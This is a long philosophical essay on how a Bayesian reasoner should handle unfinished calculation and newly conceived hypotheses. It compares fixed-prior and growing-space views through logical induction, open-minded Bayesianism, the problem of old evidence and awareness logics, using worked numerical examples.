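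Fritz and Lederman's argument for separating conceiving from processing failed once equivalent sentences could differ in content. Topics provide another way to separate the two, because they distinguish equivalent sentences without limiting anyone's ability to reason. But a model that uses topics this way leaves out unfinished calculation. In two of Kubyshkina and Petrolo's three systems, a person who grasps the topic of a logical truth is never ignorant of it. Inspector Gregory has every concept in the enormous tautology about the dog, so in those systems he would count as knowing that it is true.

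Halpern and Pucella describe an algorithm that could represent both missing concepts and limited reasoning. It first checks whether the agent is aware of every basic proposition in a sentence, then whether the sentence is true in every world she considers possible. If we put a time limit on the second check, the algorithm can answer "?" either because the agent is unaware of a basic proposition or because the check ran out of time. More time may change the answer only in the second case.

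The algorithm distinguishes the failings because the modeler supplies the list of basic propositions separately. It does not explain why a concept is missing from that list, and a defender of the fixed-prior view could say that the list is the product of earlier, unfinished thinking. The modeler also needs to know how the agent thinks. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would like a more realistic Bayesian model that does not assume a particular cognitive architecture, but says it is not obvious that one is possible.

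An awareness list requires less detail, but it can hide the difference between missing concepts and limited computation. In one of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice neither knows nor cares what method Eve uses. She can model her uncertainty with some worlds in which Eve is "aware" of the message and others in which Eve isn't, although Eve's difficulty is entirely computational.

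### Watson without the dog

A missing concept can also prevent someone from reaching a conclusion about things they understand well. *Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis, 2011) shows this with another version of the Sherlock Holmes story. In Dekel and colleagues' version, Watson had all the concepts he needed but failed to reason from the dog's silence. In Galanis's version, he wonders whether there was an intruder but has not thought about the dog. He misses what Galanis calls a theorem, that no barking implies no intruder, because he can conceive of its conclusion but not its premise.

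Once Holmes mentions the dog, Watson can use the fact that it did not bark, which was available to him all along, to conclude that nobody came. Galanis's agents make no errors within the limits of their awareness, so Watson had missed this conclusion because he had not thought of the dog, though to an observer it could look as if he had just finished a piece of reasoning. When someone settles an old question without new evidence, this therefore does not reliably show that they had been short of computing time.

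Watson's unawareness also misleads him about what Holmes knows. Suppose that the dog always barks at intruders but sometimes barks at nothing. If nobody comes, Holmes knows this when the dog is silent but not when it barks. To Watson, both situations are just "no intruder". In Heifetz and colleagues' ordered spaces, Watson's picture of Holmes's knowledge has to be a projection of Holmes's actual knowledge. Both situations project to the same state, so Holmes would have to both know and not know in that state that nobody came.

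Galanis drops this requirement and describes Holmes's knowledge separately in each space. In Watson's space, Holmes does not know whether there was an intruder. Watson is wrong about Holmes, but he could not detect the mistake with the concepts he has. The richer space always describes what Holmes knows at least as fully as the poorer one, a property Galanis calls "Awareness Leads to Knowledge".

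The model does not cover someone who can conceive of every part of a theorem but still misses it. That person is like the woman who has not factored 391, and describing either of them requires something like impossible worlds or a limited algorithm.

### Knowing that a property is missing

William III had no concept of nuclear war, but people often have part of a concept. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) describe a buyer who has read a magazine article about quantum computers. She knows that they can factor integers faster than ordinary computers, but she has never heard of the qubit states they depend on. In their logic, a concept is a combination of properties, so a quantum computer is a computer with a further property, QP. The buyer is aware of the concept "quantum computer" and of the property "computer", but not of QP.

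She can still know that there is some property P such that quantum computers are exactly the computers with P. This is awareness of unawareness, the belief that there are things one has not conceived of and cannot name. She can also reason about the missing property, QP, without being aware of it. For example, she may know that whatever sets quantum computers apart makes a machine fast at factoring.

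Halpern and Piermont give each world its own language so that an agent can wonder whether she is missing anything. If all worlds shared one language, an agent who was aware of everything would automatically know that she was, which they consider unreasonable.

Partial awareness affects what contracts people can write. Suppose that some machines have property QP, others have QP′, and the buyer wants only the first kind. If she could describe both properties and was merely uncertain which one a machine had, she could sign a contract that made the sale depend on it. She cannot write that condition because she is unaware of the properties. But she may learn that one company's machines, called T, are exactly the ones she does not want. She can then insist on a right to return the machine if it turns out to be a T, even though she still cannot say what is wrong with it.

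This is a favourable case for the fixed-prior view. Before the buyer learns what QP is, she can give a probability to "this machine has whatever makes a computer a quantum computer", and she can keep that probability when she learns what QP is. But this works only because she already has a description that picks out QP. A physicist in 1850 could refer to "some better theory of gravity", but that description did not distinguish general relativity from the other theories it might have covered. Halpern and Piermont mention a computational version of partial awareness, in which an agent can compute whether some aspects of a claim are true, but they do not develop it.

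### Hacking's possible worlds

This leaves open what probabilities a person should have when her reasoning is unfinished. Pettigrew (2020), *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on the "slightly more realistic" theory of personal probability that Ian Hacking proposed in 1967. Hacking observed that the Dutch book argument requires logical omniscience only if a guaranteed loss means a loss in every logically possible world.

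Hacking replaces these with the worlds that are personally possible for her, which Pettigrew describes as those she has not ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. A contradictory world is personally possible for someone who has not noticed the contradiction. Pettigrew argues that rationality means doing one's best from a limited perspective, so accepting a certain loss is irrational only if one could see from that perspective that the loss was certain.

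Suppose a student gives probabilities to three sentences, A, B and C. C is "A or B", but she has not looked closely enough to notice. She starts with eight worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false. If we count a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, her probabilities must be a weighted average of these values over the worlds she has not ruled out.

| What she has ruled out | Worlds left | What her probabilities must satisfy |
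|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Each is between 0 and 1 |
| Worlds in which C does not match "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most their sum |
| Also the world in which A and B are both true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.6 and C a probability of 0.4. She would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if A is true, and she would sell a similar bet on C for 40 cents. If C is "A or B", she loses at least 20 cents whatever happens, because she has to pay out on C whenever she wins on A. But while she still has all eight worlds, she would gain 80 cents in those where A is true and C is false, so she cannot yet see that the bets guarantee a loss.

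The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci worries that such a rule requires nothing, because for any logical truth, somebody might not have ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the rule can still require a lot of each person. He has taught logic many times and has ruled out every world in which "if p then q" fails to imply "if not q then not p", so the rule requires him to be certain of that principle. He also maintains that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power should be logically omniscient.

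On this account, a student can learn that a sentence she already had a probability for is true, and then she should conditionalise on it. She can also rule out worlds without learning that any such sentence is true. When she noticed that C was "A or B", she ruled out four worlds, but none of A, B and C expressed what she had learned. We could add a fourth sentence to express it, but Pettigrew points out that this would enlarge the set of personally possible worlds. She would first have to learn how the new sentence relates to the others.

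### Removing possibilities and adding them

Pettigrew makes that remark in passing, but it matters for the claim that conceiving a hypothesis is a kind of logical discovery. In his model and in the one with impossible worlds, a proof removes possibilities the agent had left open. Thinking of a new hypothesis seems to add possibilities instead.

New information and calculation can shorten a person's list of possible worlds, while a new concept can lengthen it. Suppose the woman with the electricity bill considers only whether the price rose and whether she used more units. Before the letter came and she did any subtraction, she had four possible worlds, one for each pair of answers. The letter ruled out the two in which the price rose, and the subtraction would rule out one of the other two. When her friend mentions televisions that draw current while switched off, the remaining world splits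 into one in which they added noticeably to the bill and one in which they did not.

The difference affects how she can revise her probabilities. When she rules out worlds, she can scale up the probabilities of the rest. After the friend's remark, as with the doctor's third drug, she cannot tell from her old probabilities how to divide the old world's probability. Finding a mistake in a proof also adds worlds, but she had considered them before and can return to the probabilities she gave them.

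Galanis's Watson is only an apparent exception. Thinking of the dog first turns his two states, "intruder" and "no intruder", into four. He then uses the theorem and the dog's silence to rule out all but one, which leaves him with fewer open possibilities than he started with, but only this second step resembles a proof.

A defender of the fixed-prior view can reply that the case in which the price stayed the same and she used more units covers many complete worlds rather than one. On this view, those worlds already differed in whether the television mattered, among other things, and her friend's remark let her describe that difference.

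Pettigrew's definition gives this reply some support. A world is personally possible for the woman if she has not ruled it out, and she had not ruled out a world in which idle televisions use a lot of electricity. His framework also allows sets of worlds that no sentence of hers describes. We could therefore say that her friend gave her a new sentence but no new worlds, though Pettigrew himself says the set of worlds would expand. However, his rule constrains only the probabilities of sentences she already entertains. As with de Canson's refinement view, the defender gets a fixed space of worlds but not a fixed prior over it.

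The defender can also get a prior by using the fact that a computer can list all programs mechanically. The woman could then refer to "the weight of program 10,457" before reading the program. She could be uncertain about this number as she might be about a distant digit of π, and working it out would rule out every value but one. If that program encodes the hypothesis about the television, she could have computed its probability all along, and the computation only removed possibilities.

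This seems the best reply, but it puts her in the position of the computer buyer, who could refer to a property without knowing what it was. She might work out the weight of program 10,457 without connecting it with the television in her living room, and so not know to unplug it. The defender can answer that the probability existed whether or not she made this connection, but making the connection is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by thinking of a hypothesis. Calculating the weight does not explain how she makes it.

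## What weight and what credit for past evidence a late hypothesis gets

On the fixed-prior view, how far an agent should believe a hypothesis she has just thought of depends only on the weight a rule gave it before any data came in and the probability of the data so far if it is true. On the growing-space view, the hypothesis had no earlier weight, so the agent has to choose one. She also has to decide whether data she saw before she had the idea should count in its favour.

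### Evidence that was known before the theory

Astronomers already knew about the precession of Mercury's perihelion, a slow turning of the planet's orbit, when general relativity explained it better than any earlier theory had. Most people count this in the theory's favour. But as LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* points out with this example, the astronomers were already certain of the precession. If E is the precession and H is the theory, then P(E) = 1 and

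P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H).

Conditionalising on E therefore leaves the theory's probability unchanged. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) credits the philosopher Clark Glymour with first identifying this problem in 1980.

In a well-known answer from 1983, Daniel Garber treated the missing step as a logical discovery. He proposed that the theory's probability rises when the agent learns that the theory implies the old evidence. A logically omniscient agent would already have known this, so Garber gave up logical omniscience. The proposal still has supporters and critics. The further reading in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) includes a new version by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and a paper by Howson called "Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not".

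Garber's answer suits a physicist who has a theory but has not yet derived the precession from it. Wenmackers and Romeijn object that solutions of this type assume the theory, the evidence and the relation between them are already in the agent's space. Such solutions do not explain how a theory gets into the space, which is the harder question for someone who has only just thought of the theory.

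### The alternation hypothesis without credit

In the earlier example, an agent had seen the symbols 10101010 and considered only a fair coin and a biased one. When she thought of strict alternation, she gave it full credit for the eight symbols, and its probability came to 98.2%.

Suppose she gives it no credit. The three hypotheses have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so alternation's share of the total is 1/7, or about 14.3%. The two coins divide the other 6/7 in the ratio they had already reached, which gives 74.0% to the fair coin and 11.7% to the biased one. Her probability that the next symbol is a 1 is now about 60%, compared with 99% if she had given full credit. If the symbols go on alternating, the two policies compare as follows.

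| Further symbols seen | Probability of alternation with credit for the first eight | Without credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73.9% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 97.9% |

Refusing credit for past evidence delays her by about eight symbols. This matters little if symbols arrive every second, but more when new data are rare. Ann went over wars she already knew about and came to believe that democracies seldom fight each other. She might wait decades for further cases, and if the old ones counted for nothing, her rule would have only its starting share until then.

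### Theories built to fit the data

*Predictivism* also provides a case for withholding some credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* explains it as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. *The paradox of predictivism* begins by defining accommodation as building a theory to fit the evidence. A theory that entails the evidence without having been built to fit it counts as predicting it, even if the evidence came first. The agent found alternation by looking for a pattern in the eight symbols, so on this definition she accommodated them.

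Accommodation is suspect because it is so easy. Suppose a fair coin produces the symbols 01101000. Someone can then propose that these eight symbols were bound to occur and that every later symbol will be a 1. This hypothesis gives the data probability 1, which is 256 times their probability under the fair-coin hypothesis, and one could invent a similar hypothesis for any other eight symbols.

Solomonoff's weights handle this problem automatically. A program for the invented hypothesis has to contain the eight symbols, which makes it roughly eight bits longer and divides its weight by about 256. This penalty cancels the gain from fitting those symbols. If an extra bit of program more than doubles the probability of the data, the program has compressed the data, which is a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously. An agent who can measure complexity this way does not need a separate penalty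 for accommodation.

People cannot measure the complexity of their theories so exactly. Deriving predictions from a physical theory usually requires further assumptions, for example about instruments or about which influences to ignore. A theorist who knows the results can adjust these assumptions until the predictions fit, without noticing how much complexity she has added. It is therefore reasonable to count old evidence somewhat less in favor of human theories. A defender of the fixed-prior view can accept this as a correction for overestimating the theory's prior weight.

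The size of the discount is harder to decide. Full credit multiplies the odds of alternation against the two coins by about 332, from 1 to 6 to about 55 to 1. The agent could reduce this factor by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1/2 reduces it to about 18 and gives alternation a probability of about 75%. But the agent would need a reason to choose 1/2 over 1/4 or 3/4, and the eight symbols don't provide one.

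### Why a late trader starts without a record

A mixture such as Solomonoff's can score a late hypothesis on old data by the probability the hypothesis assigns to those data, without changing the scores of the other hypotheses. In logical induction, by contrast, a trader earns money only from trades it makes after it enters the market.

A late trader's orders can still depend on past prices, so it can find a pattern in sentences that the market has already settled and bet on that pattern from its first day. But its starting funds do not depend on how well the pattern fits the past. Another trader might use the same history to bet the opposite way and start with just as much money.

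Crediting a late trader with the bets it would have won at past prices can overstate its winnings, because its own orders would have changed those prices. In the earlier market example, a program that bet on a pattern entered on day 5, turned $1 into $7.36 by day 101 and raised the price of a new case to 97 cents. Suppose it enters on day 101 instead, with the same weight, and that until then the only other trader in these sentences prices every case at 50 cents. At those prices, the program would have doubled its money on each of nine cases, turning $1 into $512. But if it had been trading, it would have pushed the prices up and ended with only $7.36.

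The new case on day 101 costs about 60 cents if the program starts with $1, 97 cents if it starts with $7.36, and the full $1 if it starts with $512. Finding the $7.36 figure requires rerunning the whole market with the program in it, because its presence changes what the other traders earn. In the rerun, those traders would face a program chosen with knowledge of the results. Dealers in ordinary markets protect themselves against better-informed customers by charging more for a share than they will pay for one. Traders in the rerun would need similar protection, and would need to know which rivals to guard against.

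Letting a late program spend winnings from bets it never made would also undermine the proof that no trader exploits the market. The proof requires a limit on the traders' combined losses, which the trading firm secures through its fixed weights and budgets. With $512 to spend, the late program alone could lose the firm about $16, although the limit for all traders was $2. More programs that would have won every past bet would enter on later days, and nothing in the construction would keep the total of their imaginary winnings finite.

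### Changing one's mind without a formula

*Radical Probabilism*, an essay on the lessons of logical induction, says that Bayesian thinking undervalues predicting things in advance. It also acknowledges that an earlier post by the same author left parts of the problem of old evidence open. The essay is mainly about the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that people can rationally change their beliefs without conditionalising.

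The usual argument against such changes is that a bookmaker could exploit an agent who made them. *Radical Probabilism* replies that this works only if the bookmaker knows how the agent will revise her beliefs. The argument applies to an agent who follows a revision rule she could state beforehand, but not to one who cannot foresee what further thought will lead her to believe. Thinking of a new hypothesis is usually unforeseen, so the argument does not require the agent to give alternation 98.2%, 75% or 14.3%.

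Jeffrey's view still constrains how her beliefs change over time. Like the prices in logical induction, they must eventually converge, and she must not expect them to move in a particular direction. According to *Radical Probabilism*, she should also correct her probabilities if things she gives 80% keep happening 90% of the time. She could learn to discount old evidence from experience in the same way. If the hypotheses she thinks of after seeing the data usually predict badly afterwards, she should give later ones less credit. But this requires a long record of earlier hypotheses, so it gives little help with the first one.

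The essay keeps the standard theory's restriction that a probability of 0 can never become positive. So if the agent now finds alternation probable, she cannot have given it a probability of 0 before she thought of it. This leaves open whether it had no probability at all, as the growing-space view holds, or already had a positive one, as the fixed-prior view holds.

### Weights that depend on a list

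An agent who gives a new hypothesis full credit for past evidence still needs a starting weight for it. In logical induction, a trader's weight depends on its place in a list of all efficient traders. But Garrabrant and colleagues' proof works for any such list that a program can produce, so each trader's place is arbitrary.

The choice of list can greatly affect early prices. In the market example, the first trader on the list treated every case as a toss-up. It was the only active trader on day 1, so the first case cost 50 cents. If we swap it with the program that bets on the pattern, the first case costs $1, because that program buys at any price. If we instead put a program that always bets against the pattern first, the first case costs nothing. Each of these lists eventually includes every efficient trader, and all of them produce logical inductors, whose prices for the provable cases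 approach $1.

Solomonoff's weights depend on the choice of universal machine, but switching from one machine to another changes every weight by at most some fixed factor. Reordering a list of traders may have no such limit, because it can move some traders ten places, others a thousand and others a million. Solomonoff's weights therefore support the fixed-prior view better than a trader's place in a list does. As the alternation example showed, though, a change of machine can still determine the result when there are few data.

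A hypothesis has a definite weight only after someone has chosen a machine or a list, whereas the product of 17 and 23 is 391 on every machine. This weakens the comparison with arithmetic that makes the fixed-prior view attractive. If a computer is already running the market with a particular list, each trader has a prior weight before it enters, and we can calculate it, but that weight is defined only for that computer.

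The woman with the electricity bill has no such list. A defender could say that her memory and habits of thought amount to one, since they determine what she would think of next and how seriously she would take it, but this list would only describe what she is going to believe. If she habitually dismissed anything to do with televisions, the weight would reflect that habit, and she would have no reason to adopt that weight. On the fixed-prior view, she should try to find the probability that the hypothesis already had. This requires a reason to prefer one list over the others, and the logical induction criterion doesn't provide one.

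*Radical Probabilism* describes an agent who can in effect decide to have a different prior. It quotes an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines giving a claim odds of a quadrillion to one against and then seeing evidence that favours it by a billion to one. Conditionalisation would leave the odds at a million to one against, but Yudkowsky would instead conclude that his original odds were wrong. On the fixed-prior view, he would be correcting a mistake in a calculation that had a right answer, whereas Jeffrey's view allows the revision to be reasonable even if there was no right answer.

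### The inspector's test strips

If no rule supplies the weight, the agent has to choose it when she thinks of the hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe how she can do this and still reason as a Bayesian in other respects. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it does not. All five test positive. The probability of this result is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If she began with equal probabilities, she now considers carelessness more than three million times as probable as care.

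The result is surprising even for a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether her test strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would make every test positive. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors and full credit for the five tests, contamination becomes 3,125 times as probable as carelessness.

Her conclusion depends on the prior she now gives contamination. If she gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the posterior probability of contamination is 99.97%. If she gives contamination a prior of 1 in 1,000 and divides the rest equally between the other two, the posterior is about 86%. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, it is about 6%. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that she use base rates or other objective information, such as how often strips turn out to be contaminated. This is sensible advice for test strips, but a new theory of gravity may have no comparable record.

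Wenmackers and Romeijn call their approach open-minded Bayesianism, and it comes in several versions. In the *vocal* version, the inspector includes a catch-all from the start and gives it an unspecified prior, written as a symbol. When she thinks of contamination, she takes its prior out of the catch-all's. The symbol then appears in every absolute probability, but she can still compute the ratios between the probabilities of explicit hypotheses. In the *silent* version, she reasons only on the assumption that one of her explicit hypotheses is true. When she thinks of a new one, she may give it any probability she likes and scale down the others, so the old evidence need not have any effect. Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a *hybrid*, in which she reasons silently until she thinks of a new hypothesis, then gives it a prior as if she had had it from the start and updates it on the old evidence.

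All these versions preserve the probability ratios between the old hypotheses, as reverse Bayesianism does. They also assume a fixed set of possible observations. The catch-all contains every way of assigning probabilities to those observations, so the approach does not cover a theory that introduces a new kind of observation.

Wenmackers and Romeijn compare their account with the philosopher John Earman's distinction between two kinds of theory change. In the milder kind, a new theory describes a possibility that was always in the space, but that people had overlooked because they are not logically omniscient. In the more radical kind, the space itself changes. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that the inspector's change of mind fits either description. In the vocal version she divides an existing catch-all, and in the silent version she extends the set of hypotheses she reasons about. Their formalism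 therefore does not settle whether the fixed-prior view or the growing-space view is right about her. They also say that she discovers how to express the probability of the new hypothesis given the old evidence, and they do not count her earlier inability to express it as a failure of logical omniscience.

### Late hypotheses that fit the past too well

A standard Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis a positive prior will, with probability 1, end up making the same predictions as that hypothesis. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) find that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, provided that only a limited number of new hypotheses ever arrive, because from some point on she is a standard Bayesian. If false hypotheses keep arriving forever, none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions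 of open-minded Bayesianism guarantees convergence.

In the silent version, she can go on giving too much probability to each new false hypothesis. In the hybrid version, a catch-all with a definite prior limits the total prior that new hypotheses can receive, but full credit for old evidence can still make a false one very probable. Suppose that a coin is fair, and that she gives this hypothesis a prior of 7/8 and the catch-all the remaining 1/8. After ten tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis on which these ten results were certain and the next toss has a 3/4 chance of landing heads. She gives it half of the catch-all's prior, or 1/16. The ten results are 1,024 times as probable on this hypothesis as on the fair-coin hypothesis, so its probability rises to 98.7%, and she expects heads on the next toss with a probability of about 75%.

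This can happen again with half of the remaining reserve, and then with half of what is left. Each halving of the prior adds only about one toss to the wait, because each toss halves the probability of the results under the fair-coin hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide use such a sequence to show that her predictions can go wrong infinitely often, even though she had the true hypothesis from the start.

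The fixed-prior view can explain the hybrid agent's mistake in this example, which is to give a large prior to the one hypothesis that fits after seeing which one it is. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, and each has a hypothesis that fits it perfectly. An agent who had to divide her reserve equally among these hypotheses before the first toss could give each one only 1/8192. After the ten tosses, the one that fits would have a probability of 12.5% instead of 98.7%. If the same reserve also had to cover longer sequences of every length, the share for each sequence would shrink towards zero as the length increased, and her predictions would return to 50%.

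So an agent can safely give a late hypothesis full credit for past evidence if its weight was fixed without regard to the data. Full credit is risky if she chose the weight after seeing the data, even if she tried to imagine what she would have chosen before. The agent who gives alternation 98.2% is right if a rule assigned it 1/8 in advance. But if she settled on 1/8 because the observed pattern looked so simple, she may have counted the same evidence twice.

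### Neutral entry and its cost

Sterkenburg and de Heide solve the convergence problem by giving a new hypothesis no credit for past evidence. Their *forward-looking* agent treats the hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability that her own successive predictions gave them. The hypothesis therefore starts at the prior she chooses for it, as alternation did at 14.3%, and only later data can change its probability.

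They prove that once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, an agent's predictions for the next symbol converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, however many false hypotheses follow. They also prove this for an agent who directly chooses each new hypothesis's probability when it arrives, provided that she limits the total she gives to all new hypotheses and never gives any single one more than a fixed maximum below 1. She could give a new hypothesis some credit for old evidence within those limits.

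The proof assumes that, for any possible data, a function unknown to the agent determines which new hypotheses arrive and what probabilities she gives them. The theorem holds for every such function, without singling one out as right. This assumption may seem to fix every future idea in advance, which would suit the fixed-prior view. Sterkenburg and de Heide recognise the tension with creative discovery, but they doubt that the mathematics commits anyone to this picture.

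The method comes from research on prediction with expert advice, which studies how to combine forecasters without assuming that any of them is right. Sterkenburg and de Heide credit Chernov and Vovk (2009) with first proposing it and also refer to Mourtada and Maillard (2017). It limits the agent's *regret*, the amount by which her total loss exceeds that of a given forecaster. Suppose that she loses log₂(1/q) bits whenever she gave probability q to the symbol that occurs. If a hypothesis H enters with share p, her probability for any later data is at least p times the probability that H gives them. Taking logarithms gives

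her loss since H entered ≤ H's loss since then + log₂(1/p).

Strict alternation loses nothing as long as the pattern continues. With a share of 1/7, her regret is at most about 2.81 bits, and she actually loses about 2.78 bits over the next eight symbols. If further hypotheses later use up the reserve, the relevant share is 1/8 and the bound is 3 bits. These bounds hold whether or not alternation, or any other hypothesis, is true.

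Logical induction treats late traders similarly. They enter without a record, and a trader's weight and budget limit how much it can ever earn from the market. In both cases, the protection is weaker for later arrivals. For example, if the forward-looking agent sets aside a reserve of 1/8 and gives the first new hypothesis half of it, the second a quarter of it, and so on, her regret relative to the nth is at most n + 3 bits.

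Earman worried that theories taken from a catch-all would start with ever smaller probabilities, until new ones had little chance of success. Sterkenburg and de Heide reply that the real danger is new theories gaining too much probability. They are right about agents who give full credit for old evidence, but a milder form of Earman's worry applies to agents who give none. The hundredth new hypothesis might have a regret bound of 103 bits. Even if it predicted every symbol perfectly, as alternation does, and its rival was a fair coin, it could need about a hundred symbols to gain much influence. The agent can shorten this delay for a hypothesis she finds promising by giving it more of the reserve, but that leaves less for the others, and the theorems do not determine which hypothesis should get more.

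## What the logical induction model leaves out

Logical induction covers only cases where someone overlooks a hypothesis she could have described in words she already had. The agent who overlooked alternation and the food inspector with the contaminated test strips are both examples. The model's reasoner prices the sentences of a single formal language, which never gains new sentences. The model also fixes in advance when each trader enters, and its reasoner makes forecasts but no choices. A defender of the fixed-prior view could fill some of these gaps by extending the model, but others come from the view itself.

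### Concepts the language does not contain

Arithmetic has a small vocabulary, but it can describe every program and therefore every concept that a program could apply, including Ann's missing concept "type of regime". If we encode what she remembers about each country as a number, some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when no two of the democracies have fought a war.

To cover physical theories, one can add symbols for observations to the language, such as D1, D2 and D3 for successive readings of an instrument. The language can then express every computable theory about those readings. A defender can claim that such a language contained the concept of an electron all along, as part of some program that predicts what physicists observe.

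This reply is weaker for symbols that nobody has yet given a meaning. Suppose D17 is such a symbol, priced at 40 cents, and a physicist who has just thought of the hypothesis that protons have parts uses D17 to stand for it. If the old price were her hypothesis's prior, its probability would be 40%. But she could equally have used D17 for the claim that protons have no parts, and the same price would then have given her hypothesis 60%. The difference comes only from her choice of label. Spare symbols therefore leave room for a new concept, as a catch-all does, without giving it a probability.

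A more general market, which so far exists only as a sketch, does not use a complete language. Its traders buy and sell goods at prices between $0 and $1, and a good need not be a sentence. The market starts with one good and adds another each day, and traders enter at the same rate. A new trader may bring a supply of a new good. A concept could therefore arrive as a good that had no price the day before, which is much closer to the growing-space view.

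This market also has no built-in logic. In logical induction, the prices of a sentence and its negation come to add up to $1 because the model calculates the value of shares only under assignments that obey the usual rules for "not". The aim of the sketch is instead to find the rules that follow from trades nobody could regret. For example, anyone should be willing to swap a ticket that pays only if it rains after a cloudy morning for one that pays whenever it rains. This corresponds to the rule that "A and B" implies B.

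The sketch of this market doesn't include an algorithm that a computer could run, or a proof that no trader exploits the prices. It requires every strategy from some rich class to appear eventually but doesn't specify the class. It also has no rule for which good comes next, which is the most important omission here. If the goods came from a list drawn up in advance, a defender of the fixed-prior view could give each one a weight before it entered the market, and that view would apply again. The defender would have nothing to give a weight to if the goods came from outside the market.

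### Translating between an old language and a new one

Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, start with two languages and do not assume that both are part of a larger one. The languages may belong to two people, or to one person before and after her awareness grows.

In an example from Guerdjikova and colleagues, one person describes the price of oil in steps of $10 and another in steps of 100 yuan, or $15. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between $75 and $105, which the first person cannot express. The widest range she can express that lies inside it is $80 to $100, called the inner translation, and the narrowest that contains it is $70 to $110, called the outer translation. If she gives the inner one a probability of 0.3 and the outer one 0.5, the new claim should get a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, but her old probabilities don't determine which.

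Now suppose the second person allows for negative oil prices, which occurred briefly early in the Covid pandemic, while the first assumes they are impossible. "Below 200 yuan" then has no outer translation, because nothing the first person can state covers a negative price. Her old probabilities therefore set no upper limit on the probability of the new claim. Guerdjikova and colleagues call her limitation restricted awareness. Coarse awareness is their term for merely failing to draw a distinction, such as the one between $70 and $75.

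Restricted awareness can also make different claims look equivalent. Someone who has never heard of the platypus may think "it is a mammal" and "it does not lay eggs" are true of the same animals. When she hears of a mammal that lays eggs, she learns that the two claims are not equivalent, as with "tails" and "lion" in Mahtani's coin example.

A logical inductor has restricted awareness of this kind only if its designer builds a false assumption into the axioms. If "oil prices are never negative" is on the list of theorems, it stays there, because the deductive process never withdraws a theorem. The designer can avoid this by leaving claims about oil and animals out of the axioms.

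The main theorem in *Do You Know What I Mean?* is that, under a technical condition, a single state space can represent two languages if and only if translations between them meet three consistency requirements. A defender of the fixed-prior view may welcome this result, because a person's earlier and later languages can then both be partial descriptions of one space. But Guerdjikova and colleagues construct that space from both languages, so they must already have the later one. The earlier language would fit into many larger spaces, and the theorem doesn't identify which one the person's next idea will require. It also doesn't assign probabilities to the space.

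Their model represents differences in language, but its agents are logically omniscient and so have no calculations left to finish. Logical induction represents unfinished calculation within a single language. An extension could cover both by adding sentences to the logical induction market as a person's language grows. This would fill the gap in the logical induction model, but it would not be enough to save the fixed-prior view, which also requires each new sentence to have had a weight before it entered the language.

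### Naming a sentence that has no price

We can use the economists' introspection conditions to test whether an unpriced sentence in the market is like something a person has not conceived of. The conditions require that an agent never know she is unaware of a particular thing, and that when she is unaware of something, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it. If we count a logical inductor as unaware of any sentence that is not on the day's list of prices, and as knowing any sentence whose price is close to $1, it violates both conditions.

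For example, take the sentence "0 = 0" and put 2^(2^n) negation signs in front of it. Call the result L(n). By day 10, the number of signs has 309 digits. Unless the traders' time limits are extremely long, no trader active on day n can write out L(n), so it is not on that day's list. But the sentence "L(n) is not on the list for day n" is short, because it describes L(n) without writing it out. Arithmetic can express this sentence because the market's algorithm is a computer program. Running the algorithm for day n would confirm the sentence, so it is a theorem.

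An efficient program can write out these short sentences one after another, so by provability induction their price on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For large n, the reasoner is almost certain on day n that it has no considered price for L(n). It is also almost certain that it does not know L(n), which violates the economists' plausibility condition as well.

A defender can reply that the conditions are too strict for anyone who can refer to a sentence by description. A person may know that she has no opinion about the last sentence of a book she has never opened. This is a good reply, but in making it the defender accepts that being off the list is a different condition from lacking a concept. L(n) has an even number of negations, so it is only a long way of writing "0 = 0". The reasoner knows that 0 = 0 but cannot process L(n). The man who had never thought of driveway regulations might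 likewise refer to "rule 12 of the city code", but this would not help him with his driveway unless he knew what the rule was about.

The reasoner can also prove that some sentence has no price today, because each day's list is finite and the language is infinite. It can also learn how often it will be surprised. Suppose that on a third of all days, some sentence that was not on the previous day's list enters at more than 90 cents, and that no efficient program can predict which days. The price of "this will happen tomorrow" will then settle near 33 cents, by the same reasoning as for the digits of π.

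### Inferring that one has missed something

Economists have found this kind of general belief harder to model. Grant and Quiggin (2009), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, study games in which players differ in which possible moves they have thought of. A player believes whatever is true in every course of the game that he considers possible. They prove that he can never believe there is a proposition he is unaware of. The claim is false if it concerns propositions in his own language, because he is aware of all of them, and if it concerns a larger language, his picture of the game doesn't determine whether it is true.

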